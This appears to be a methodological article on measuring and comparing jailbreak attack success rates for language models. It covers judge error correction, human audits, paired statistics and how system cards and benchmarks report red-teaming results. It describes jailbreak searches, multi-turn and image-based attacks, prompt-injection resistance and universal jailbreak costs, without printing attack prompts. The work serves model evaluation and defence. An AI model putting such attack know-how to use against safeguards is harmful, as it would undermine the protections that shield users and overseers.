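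PPI++ does not divide by TPR − FPR, so a poor evaluator harms the estimate less. If the evaluator's verdicts were unrelated to the human labels, the best λ would be close to zero and the estimate would depend almost entirely on the human labels.

Lee and colleagues argue that methods of this kind can become biased when the labelled and unlabelled responses come from different distributions. PPI++ therefore suits a team that can label a random sample of the batch it is reporting. The 1978 correction can still work when the share of successes differs between the labelled and unlabelled responses, but only if the evaluator's error rates stay the same.

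### Accuracy in published audits

*TreeTeaming* (Li, Li and Shao, 2026) is a rare example of a multimodal attack paper that checks its judge against human labels. Its system searches for strategies that combine text and images, and achieved an average ASR of 89.5% across 12 vision-language models, as judged by Llama Guard 3. Three people labelled 200 randomly chosen responses as harmful or safe, and their agreement had a Fleiss' kappa of 0.81. Llama Guard 3 matched the majority label on 91% of the responses, and GPT-4o-mini on 94%.

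Li and colleagues don't report the TPR or FPR, so readers can't use the formula above, but they can still use the accuracy to limit the possible error. If the evaluator is wrong on 9% of responses, the ASR can differ from the true rate by at most 9 points, and only if the mistakes are all false positives or all false negatives. If the audited sample is typical of the whole experiment, the true average lies between 80.5% and 98.5%, before allowing for sampling error. For a very safe target, an error of 9 points could be larger than the ASR itself.

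Another audit in the same paper shows how much an accuracy of 91% can hide. TreeTeaming has a checker that rejects test cases that don't follow the intended strategy, and one person labelled 200 of its decisions:

| | Follows the strategy | Doesn't follow it |
|---|---|---|
| Checker accepts | 170 | 15 |
| Checker rejects | 3 | 12 |

The checker was right in 182 cases, or 91%, but it accepted 15 of the 27 cases it should have rejected, a false positive rate of 56%. Llama Guard 3 may have done much better on the harmless responses, but its accuracy alone doesn't show that.

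Li and colleagues also recalculated the ASRs with GPT-4o-mini as the judge. The rate rose from 87.6% to 89.8% for GPT-4o and fell from 61.6% to 61.4% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. These small changes suggest that the choice between the two judges matters little, but judges that share errors would also give similar rates.

Luo and Han (2026), in *CASCADE Against Jailbreaks*, audited four judges for a study of text attacks and defenses. They took 25 successes and 25 failures from each of ten experiments, as decided by a majority vote of automated judges. They then labelled all 500 themselves. The HarmBench classifier had the highest accuracy, at 82% without defenses and 90% with them.

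The higher accuracy with defenses doesn't show that defenses make responses easier to judge, because Luo and Han had picked four of the ten experiments for having many automated labels that looked questionable. The decimals in the published figures fit 350 responses without defenses and 150 with them, so all four experiments probably belong to the group without defenses, where they would have lowered the accuracy.

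The accuracy figures are also limited because they describe an equal mix of declared successes and failures, while the experiments had ASRs from near 0% to 100%. Correcting those ASRs would require separate error rates for each kind of experiment. The audit is better suited to choosing a judge, which was Luo and Han's purpose, but the HarmBench classifier beat the GPT-4 judge by only about two responses in 350 without defenses. Its lead was clearer with defenses.

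### Tuning the judge on the labels

A team that uses human labels to improve its judge needs new labels to measure the result. Wahi tuned a judge's instructions on 15 code directories that senior engineers had scored for quality. The judge matched the engineers' scores exactly 80% of the time on those 15, but only 51.9% of the time on the full benchmark of 54 directories.

The full benchmark apparently includes the 15 tuning cases. If the judge still matched the engineers on 12 of those, it matched only 16 of the other 39, or 41%.

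Tuning may not explain the whole drop. A model calibrated on the engineers' scores produced the reference scores for the other 39 directories, so the judge might match those scores less often even without overfitting. With only 15 cases, agreement on 12 is compatible with a long-run rate of about 52% to 96%, so luck could also account for much of the difference.

Even the 51.9% may be slightly too high, because it was the best result from six versions of the judge tested on the same 54 directories. The judge rated code, not attacks, but a red team has the same problem if it adjusts its rubric until the evaluator agrees with 50 human labels. The team can avoid this by setting aside part of the labelled data and testing the final evaluator on it only once.

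### What small audits can establish

A small audit can reveal a bad evaluator. If people check 20 attacks that the evaluator marked as successful and find that 10 of them failed, the evaluator's precision is almost certainly below 75%. But an audit of this size can't show that an evaluator is good enough to measure small differences, because even 20 correct verdicts out of 20 are compatible with a precision as low as 83%.

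*ARES* (Liang, Ma and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that searches for weaknesses in a language model and in the reward model used to train it, then repairs both. In a small audit, three security researchers labelled 100 text responses from the search itself, which is the right material to test. They agreed with all of the judge's "safe" verdicts and, on average, with 96% of its "unsafe" ones. A second judge, DeepSeek-V3.2, agreed with 98% of the "safe" verdicts and 97% of the "unsafe" ones.

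These percentages measure how often each verdict was right, so the 96% is the judge's precision. Calculating the TPR or FPR would require the number of responses in each group, which Liang and colleagues don't report. The annotators used the same rubric as the judge, so the audit tested whether the judge applied the rubric correctly but not whether the rubric captured the right kind of harm.

The evaluator could still wrongly label some responses "safe", even though all the "safe" verdicts checked here matched the human labels. When an audit finds no errors in *k* responses, the 95% upper limit on the error rate is about 3/*k*. If 50 of the 100 responses had "safe" verdicts, the limit for those verdicts would be about 6%.

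If 6% of the evaluator's "safe" verdicts were missed failures, the effect would be small for the original model, where the search found weaknesses at a rate of 63.5%. After the repair, the reported rate was only 4.3%, and the missed failures would add 5.7 points, more than doubling it. To show that fewer than 1% of the "safe" verdicts on the repaired model were wrong, annotators would have to read about 300 of them without finding an error.

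## Comparing models and reporting the results

An audit lets a team correct one model's attack success rate (ASR), but most people who read a published ASR want to know whether it is higher or lower than another model's. *Comparison requires valid measurement*, by Alexandra Chouldechova and colleagues at Microsoft, sets out two conditions that such a comparison must meet.

### The two conditions

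The two ASRs have to measure the same thing, a condition Chouldechova and colleagues call conceptual coherence. To define what an ASR measures, an evaluator states what counts as a success, which harmful goals the test represents, and what resources and information the attacker has. Ignoring this condition is like comparing three-year survival on a standard treatment with two-year survival on a new one. Enrolling more patients wouldn't help, because the two figures cover different periods. Comparing the best-of-392 ASR for Generation Exploitation with the one-shot ASR for GCG had the same problem.

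The other condition, measurement validity, requires each ASR to accurately estimate the quantity it is meant to measure. The test requests must represent the intended goals, and the judge must apply the intended criterion to both models.

Putting both models through the same procedure doesn't guarantee either condition. If a developer trains a new model on a public test, that test doesn't measure the new model the way it measured the old one. The procedures also don't have to be identical. Chouldechova and colleagues give the example of measuring toxic speech in Canada, which requires different prompts in English and French but a single definition of toxic speech. Similarly, text and audio versions of a red-teaming test may need different judges, as long as both judges apply the same criterion.

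### Equal accuracy, unequal rates

Even a judge that is equally accurate on two models can make one look more vulnerable. In an example from Chouldechova and colleagues, two models have the same true success rate of 50%, and the judge is right on 80% of the responses from each. Yet the expected ASR is 46% for one and 60% for the other. These figures imply the following error rates:

| | Model 1 | Model 2 |
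|---|---|---|
| True success rate | 50% | 50% |
| True positive rate (TPR) | 76% | 90% |
| False positive rate (FPR) | 16% | 30% |
| Accuracy | 80% | 80% |
| Expected ASR | 46% | 60% |

The judge misses more of the real successes against model 1 and produces more false positives on model 2. Both kinds of error lower accuracy, but misses lower the measured ASR while false positives raise it. A team therefore has to measure the TPR and FPR separately for each model.

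Chouldechova and colleagues cite a jailbreak study by Andriushchenko and colleagues in which both judges often mistook Claude 2.1's distinctive way of responding safely for harmful behaviour, an error they rarely made on other models. In the same study, a rule-based judge gave Claude Haiku an attack success rate of 24% and Claude 3.5 Sonnet 40%, while a ChatGPT judge gave them 64% and 36%. If both judges were meant to apply the same criterion, at least one of those rankings must be wrong.

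Language models may favor their own answers when they act as judges, so an evaluator should be especially careful when the judge is one of the models under test. A judge's error rates can also differ between attacks.

### Test requests that aren't harmful

Even an accurate judge can't make a test useful if its requests are harmless. The comparison by Chu and colleagues uses 160 requests, ten in each of 16 categories drawn from companies' usage policies, and some are fairly innocent. Models answered many of the 160 without any jailbreak. The ASR for a single plain attempt was 31% to 52% overall, depending on the model, and 80% to 94% in some categories, such as adult content.

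Chouldechova and colleagues checked the ten requests about political activities against OpenAI's policy. Answering one of them would clearly have broken the policy, seven were borderline, and two were clearly allowed. Chu and colleagues had presented an ASR above 80% for GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 in this category as a failure to enforce the policy. But much of that figure may come from models answering questions the policy allowed.

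Harmless requests can also distort a ranking. Suppose that 40 of 200 test requests are harmless, and that two models each give harmful answers to 32 of the other 160. The first model also answers the 40 harmless requests, and a judge that checks only for compliance counts those answers as successful attacks, giving the model an ASR of 36%. The second model refuses the harmless requests and has an ASR of 16%. It looks 20 points safer only because it refused harmless requests.

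To prevent this, people can check the goals against the success criterion before the test and remove those that don't qualify. With multimodal requests, they have to check the text and the medium together, because a badly drawn picture can turn a harmful request into a harmless one.

Comparisons between types of harm can also mislead because the requests may differ in difficulty. If a model has a higher ASR for adult content than for hate speech, the adult-content requests may have been easier to get answered. Chouldechova and colleagues liken this to giving a novice test in one subject and a graduate test in another. The comparison makes sense if both sets of requests come from real use, because it then describes how often each kind of failure occurs there.

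### Choosing the attacks and the budget

Evaluators can replay the same stored attacks on every model or run a fresh search against each. Stored attacks give a matched pair of results for every goal, but they tend to favor models they were not made for.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety document published with the model, reports a test on a fixed set of prompts that attacker models had written to break GPT models. Astra refused more of these prompts than two earlier models, GPT-5.5 Thinking and GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI says it expected this because the prompts were designed to break earlier models, so some of Astra's lead may come from the choice of prompts. Half of the prompts came from an attacker whose output OpenAI hadn't used in training, so the test provides some evidence about unfamiliar attacks, but the older models were still at a disadvantage.

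If the budgets are equal, running a new search on each model gives it attacks made for it. The security nonprofit FAR.AI (2026) took an intermediate approach in *FAR.AI Launches AI Security Leaderboard Revealing Hundredfold Gap*, running 1,000 randomly assembled attacks and 500 expert-guided ones against each of four models.

The form of the attack can change the ranking too. Cisco tested 15 commercial models with single prompts and with conversations in which the attacker adapted to the replies. According to Help Net Security's *Frontier AI models collapse under multi-turn AI attacks, Cisco finds* (2026), Gemini 3 Pro's ASR rose from about 18% with single prompts to 73% in conversation. Amazon's Nova 2 Lite had a relatively high ASR with single prompts but the lowest in conversation, at about 8%. More than half of the models had a gap of at least 15 points between the two tests, which an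 average would hide. Cisco (2026) suggests that developers publish the ASR for each family of attack strategies and manually review any model with a gap above 15 points.

A high ASR alone doesn't make an attack useful for comparing models, because the attack also has to separate safe models from unsafe ones. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, calculates how much a failed attack reveals. If an attack succeeds 90% of the time on unsafe models and 10% of the time on safe ones, a single failure is nine times as likely with a safe model as with an unsafe one. If it instead succeeds 85% of the time on safe models, a failure is only 1.5 times as likely with a safe model, which is weak evidence that the model is safe.

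### Deciding what the target includes

A model's name doesn't fully identify the target, because ASR can also depend on settings such as reasoning mode. When Cisco turned on reasoning mode for Grok 4.1 Fast, the model's ASR in conversation fell by more than 40 points, from 88% to roughly half that.

Results also depend on whether the test includes the filters and other parts of the deployed product. OpenAI ran the jailbreak tests of Astra without the safeguards that it uses in production. For its GPT-Live voice models, OpenAI describes evaluations that match the deployed set-up, in which the voice model can pass complicated work to another model. Both choices are sensible, but attack success rates from the two kinds of test can't be compared. System prompts, which a developer adds before the user's message, can also change a model's behaviour, so the evaluator should either give every model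 the same one or test each product with its own.

Evaluators also need a rule for counting blocked and invalid runs. Suppose 200 goals end in 40 harmful answers, 120 refusals, 20 blocks by a filter and 20 technical errors. The ASR is 20% if the evaluator counts every goal, 22% if they exclude technical errors, and 25% if they exclude both errors and blocks. The total should include blocks if the target is the whole service. If all 20 runs with technical errors had produced harmful answers, the ASR would have been 30%, so evaluators should repeat such runs where they can and report how many remain invalid.

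Voice models are harder to score because a safeguard can act partway through an answer. GPT-Live's safeguards check the speech during the conversation and can interrupt a reply, but the user may already have heard the harmful part. A reasonable rule is to score whatever reached the user and record the interruption separately.

### Text, image and audio versions of one goal

Researchers can test the effect of a medium by giving a model the same goals in different media. In *Beyond Words*, Derner and Batistič translated adversarial prompts into seven languages and gave them to multimodal models both as ordinary text and as pictures of that text. The pictures raised the ASR and lowered the refusal rate, most of all in languages with less training data, such as Slovenian and Czech. *A Safety Report on GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro, Qwen3-VL, Doubao 1.8* (2026) also found that safety results depend on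 the medium, the language and the evaluation method. A model therefore needs a separate ASR for each medium, because a single average depends on how many text, image and audio tests the evaluator included.

Only the medium should differ between two versions of a request, so that a difference in results shows the medium's effect. If an evaluator rewrites the request to suit a picture, the new wording may account for some of the change. The target also has to be able to read the picture or understand the recording, which a separate comprehension question can check. The judge may be less accurate on responses to pictures, so it needs a separate audit for each version. Otherwise, a higher FPR on one version would look like a weakness in the target.

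### A worked comparison

Suppose a team tests two models, A and B, on the same 200 goals. It runs a fresh search against each model with the same budget and saves one response per goal. The team then audits the final evaluator separately for each model.

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| ASR from the search judge | 60% | 50% |
| ASR from the final evaluator | 40% | 42% |
| Final evaluator's TPR | 80% | 90% |
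| Final evaluator's FPR | 10% | 20% |
| Corrected success rate | 43% | 31% |

The search judge ranks A as more vulnerable. The final evaluator puts B slightly ahead, and correcting for its errors puts A in front again. The correction is the one from the previous section:

A: (0.40 − 0.10) / (0.80 − 0.10) = 0.43

B: (0.42 − 0.20) / (0.90 − 0.20) = 0.31

The final evaluator counted 80 responses from A and 84 from B as successes. At these error rates, about 11 of A's and 27 of B's were false successes. The evaluator also missed about 17 real successes against A but only 6 against B.

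A team that audited both models together might have used the average error rates, a TPR of 85% and an FPR of 15%. The corrected rates would then be 36% for A and 39% for B, so B would still look more vulnerable. Overall accuracy wouldn't have revealed the problem either, since the evaluator is right on about 86% of A's responses and 83% of B's.

So A appears more vulnerable by about 11 percentage points. But each model had only 200 goals, and a different 200 would have given different rates. For a simple 95% interval, the team adds the sampling variances of the two ASRs, takes the square root, divides by the gap between TPR and FPR (0.70 for both models) and multiplies by 1.96:

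1.96 × √(0.40 × 0.60/200 + 0.42 × 0.58/200) / 0.70 = 0.138

The interval runs from about −2 to +25 points, so the data are compatible with A being much more vulnerable than B or slightly less vulnerable.

Even this interval is too narrow, because it treats the audited error rates as exact. If the audit of each model covered 100 real successes and 100 real failures, the interval widens to about −6 to +29 points. Testing more goals would narrow it, but the audit alone leaves a margin of error of almost 11 points. With the same audit, the team would therefore need roughly 2,000 goals per model for the interval around an 11-point difference to exclude zero.

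### Intervals and paired tests

The interval above treats the two sets of results as independent, although both models were tested on the same goals. Some goals are hard to achieve against any model and others are easy, so a goal achieved against one model is more likely to be achieved against the other. A paired analysis removes this shared variation by using the goals on which the two models' results differ.

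Suppose two other models, C and D, have these results on 200 shared goals:

| | D: success | D: failure |
|---|---|---|
| C: success | 45 | 25 |
| C: failure | 10 | 120 |

C has an ASR of 35% and D has 27.5%, a difference of 7.5 points. Treated as independent samples, these rates give an interval from about −2 to +17 points. The paired interval uses the 25 goals achieved only against C and the 10 achieved only against D:

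1.96 × √(25 + 10 − (25 − 10)²/200) / 200 = 0.057

It runs from about 2 to 13 points. McNemar's test, the standard test for such data, uses only the 35 goals with different outcomes. If the models were equally vulnerable, each of these would be like a coin toss, and a split at least as uneven as 25 to 10 would occur about 1.7% of the time.

Pairing would also narrow the interval for the difference between A and B. If the final evaluator's verdicts on the two models had a correlation of 0.5, the interval would run from about 2 to 21 points before accounting for the audit's uncertainty, and from about −3 to +26 afterwards, which again includes zero. A paired test on uncorrected verdicts also picks up differences in the evaluator's errors, so a significant result may only mean that the evaluator has a higher FPR on one of the models.

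Confidence intervals also have to treat each goal as one unit, even if the evaluator scored many responses to it. Say a team makes ten attempts at each of 50 goals and reports that 30% of the 500 responses succeeded. A formula for 500 independent responses gives a margin of error of 4 points. But if responses to the same goal have a correlation of 0.5, the 500 responses carry about as much information as 91 independent ones, and the margin is more than 9 points. The team can get the right margin with a bootstrap that draws goals at random and keeps all the responses to each goal together.

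Published tests can have far fewer goals than their totals suggest. *Same Model, Different Weakness* (2026) reports 52,272 harm ratings of four multimodal models, but they cover only 363 scenarios, with 144 ratings each. iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* describes a test by the security company Gray Swan in which OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated 0.8% of the time across 25 scenarios. Cheating once in 25 runs would be a rate of 4%, so Gray Swan presumably ran each scenario several times. The extra runs make the results for those 25 scenarios more precise but add little information about others.

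Training an attacker by reinforcement learning adds another source of chance. One training run may produce a strong strategy while an otherwise identical run with different random choices does not. Suppose a team trains five attackers against each of two models. The ASRs are 38%, 41%, 44%, 52% and 55% for the first model, and 30%, 35%, 36%, 48% and 51% for the second. The averages are 46% and 40%, but with only five runs each, the 95% interval for the difference is about −6 to +18 points. If the team had trained only one attacker per model, it could have found an ASR anywhere from 25 points higher to 13 points lower for the first model than for the second. The team would need more training runs to reduce this uncertainty, because testing each attacker on even thousands of goals doesn't reduce the variation between runs.

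### What system cards and benchmarks report

MLCommons, an industry consortium, included images in an early version of its jailbreak benchmark. In *AILuminate Security*, Goel, Parrish and colleagues (2025) tested five models that accept images, using 400 requests built from 200 pictures and two attack tactics. They sent the plain requests first, then the attacked versions, and scored both with the same judge. The share of safe responses fell from 83.25% to 57.98%, a difference of about 25 points that they call the resilience gap. This measure is useful because it shows how many failures the attacks added to those from the plain requests.

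The judge read the request, the response and a human-written description of the picture. Goel and colleagues didn't give it the picture itself because many models had misunderstood the pictures in earlier work. This is practical for 200 fixed pictures, but a search that generates new pictures would need a new description for each.

They also compared the judge with human labels on responses to the plain requests. It missed 5.5% of the unsafe responses and flagged 9.0% of the safe ones. If the same error rates held under attack, the corrected resilience gap would be about 30 points. For the text benchmark, they tested the same judge model, with different instructions, on responses to attacked requests. It missed 17.1% of the unsafe responses and flagged 29.7% of the safe ones. If the image judge did as badly under attack, the corrected gap would be about 14 points. An audit of responses to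 the attacked image requests would show which figure is closer.

The average also depends heavily on which models and tactics the benchmark includes, since one of the two tactics worked every time on one model and never on another. Goel and colleagues withheld the models' names and skipped any model that failed to run, which was reasonable because they were testing the method, not ranking products. MLCommons plans to bring the image benchmark up to the level of the text one.

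In a short section on images, OpenAI's Astra system card reports the share of safe responses to disallowed requests that combined text and pictures. Astra generally did better than GPT-5.6 Sol. It did worse on hate, but OpenAI describes that drop as "not statistically significant". The section's text doesn't name the statistical test or give the grader's error rates. It also doesn't mention any attempt to disguise or refine the requests, so the results are more comparable to those for the MLCommons benchmark's plain requests than to those for its attacks.

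A drop in safety that isn't statistically significant may still be large. If a model gave 3 unsafe answers to 100 requests and its successor gave 7, the 95% interval for the increase, treating the two samples as independent, would run from about −2 to +10 percentage points. The increase would not be significant, but the rate of unsafe answers could still have more than quadrupled. Publishing the interval would let readers see this.

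OpenAI's jailbreak tests in the same document come closer to supporting a comparison between models. They include 95% intervals for the fixed prompts and attackers that OpenAI hadn't used in training. For adaptive attacks over several turns, OpenAI reports how the result changes with the number of attempts, and counts the model as successful only if it resists all of them. OpenAI also tells readers not to compare most scores from earlier system cards directly with the new ones, because its policies, graders and test data have changed. It reports new scores for some earlier models to allow a fairer comparison.

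For prompt injections, OpenAI reports that average resistance per query rose from 96.23% to 99.79%. If every query had the same independent chance of success, this gain of less than four points would cut an attacker's chance of succeeding at least once in 100 queries from 98% to 19%. Reports therefore have to give the attacker's budget beside the rate, as Gray Swan does in its prompt-injection results, which give the share of cases in which an attacker succeeded within 15 attacks.

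FAR.AI compares models by the cost of finding a "universal jailbreak", an attack that works on more than three-quarters of the harmful requests in a domain such as biological weapons. It found one for about $58 on Grok 4.5 and $278 on Gemini 3.1 Pro. It found none on Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol, and reports their cost as more than $14,200. Reporting a minimum cost after a failed search is better than calling the models unbreakable. Of the 1,000 random attacks, 18 were universal jailbreaks on Gemini and none were on Claude, which puts the 95% upper limit for Claude at about 0.3% of such attacks. Because the threshold is high, a few scattered false positives can't make a failed attack count as a universal jailbreak, but an attack that makes the judge err on most requests could still be counted as one.

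### When one failure is enough

A failure rate is often unnecessary, because one verified failure is enough to disprove a claim that a model never produces a certain output, show that a safeguard has a gap, or give developers something to fix. For the most severe harms, one failure may be enough to delay a release. Goel and colleagues point out that an attacker needs to succeed only once, so one harmful response could represent nearly the same risk as many.

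To verify a failure, the team has to confirm that the goal was harmful and that the response met the criterion, with an expert's help if necessary. It also has to save the exact input, media, response and model version, and rule out a technical fault. Repeating the attack shows whether others can expect the same result, but a single confirmed leak of someone's phone number is a failure even if it never happens again.

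The Frontier Model Forum, an industry group, has proposed a way to rate individual jailbreaks without using a success rate. The draft, described in Tom's Hardware's *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains*, scores each one from 0 to 3 on how much it adds to an attacker's abilities, how widely it applies, how easy it is to use and how easy it is to discover. It focuses on cyberattacks, and the group advises against relying on it yet.

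One failure can't show which of two models is safer, and it may be only weak evidence of how often a model fails. Kaur considers using a test of 520 requests to decide between failure rates of 1% and 0.5%. A rate of 1% would produce about five failures, so observing just one is evidence for the lower rate, and observing none would be stronger evidence.

A clean result is much weaker evidence when failures are rarer. If the failure rate is either 0.1% or 0.05%, a clean result on 520 requests is 77% as likely under the higher rate as under the lower one, so it barely helps to choose between them. The evaluator would need about 4,600 requests without a failure for that result to be only a tenth as likely under the higher rate as under the lower one. These figures assume that the requests are independent and that the judge misses no failures.

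### What to report

The table lists what readers need to interpret a comparison, with example entries for two invented models, A and B. A multimodal test needs a separate set of results for each medium.

| Item | What to state | Models A and B |
|---|---|---|
| Target | Version, settings, system prompt, filters | Same system prompt, default settings, no filters |
| Goals | Number, source, check that they are harmful | 200 shared goals, all checked by people |
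| Attack | Stored or fresh; queries, turns and generated media per goal; training runs | Fresh search, up to 50 queries per goal, no training |
| Success | Written criterion and counting rule | Usable harmful help; one saved response per goal |
| Blocked and invalid runs | Number of each, and how they count | None |
| Search judge | Version, inputs, ASR | Text only; A 60%, B 50% |
| Final evaluator | Version, inputs, ASR | Request, media and response; A 40%, B 42% |
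| Human audit | Labels, TPR and FPR for each model | 100 real successes and 100 real failures each; A 80% and 10%, B 90% and 20% |
| Corrected rates | Estimate for each model | A 43%, B 31% |
| Difference | Estimate, 95% interval, paired or not | 11 points, −6 to +29, unpaired, audit included |
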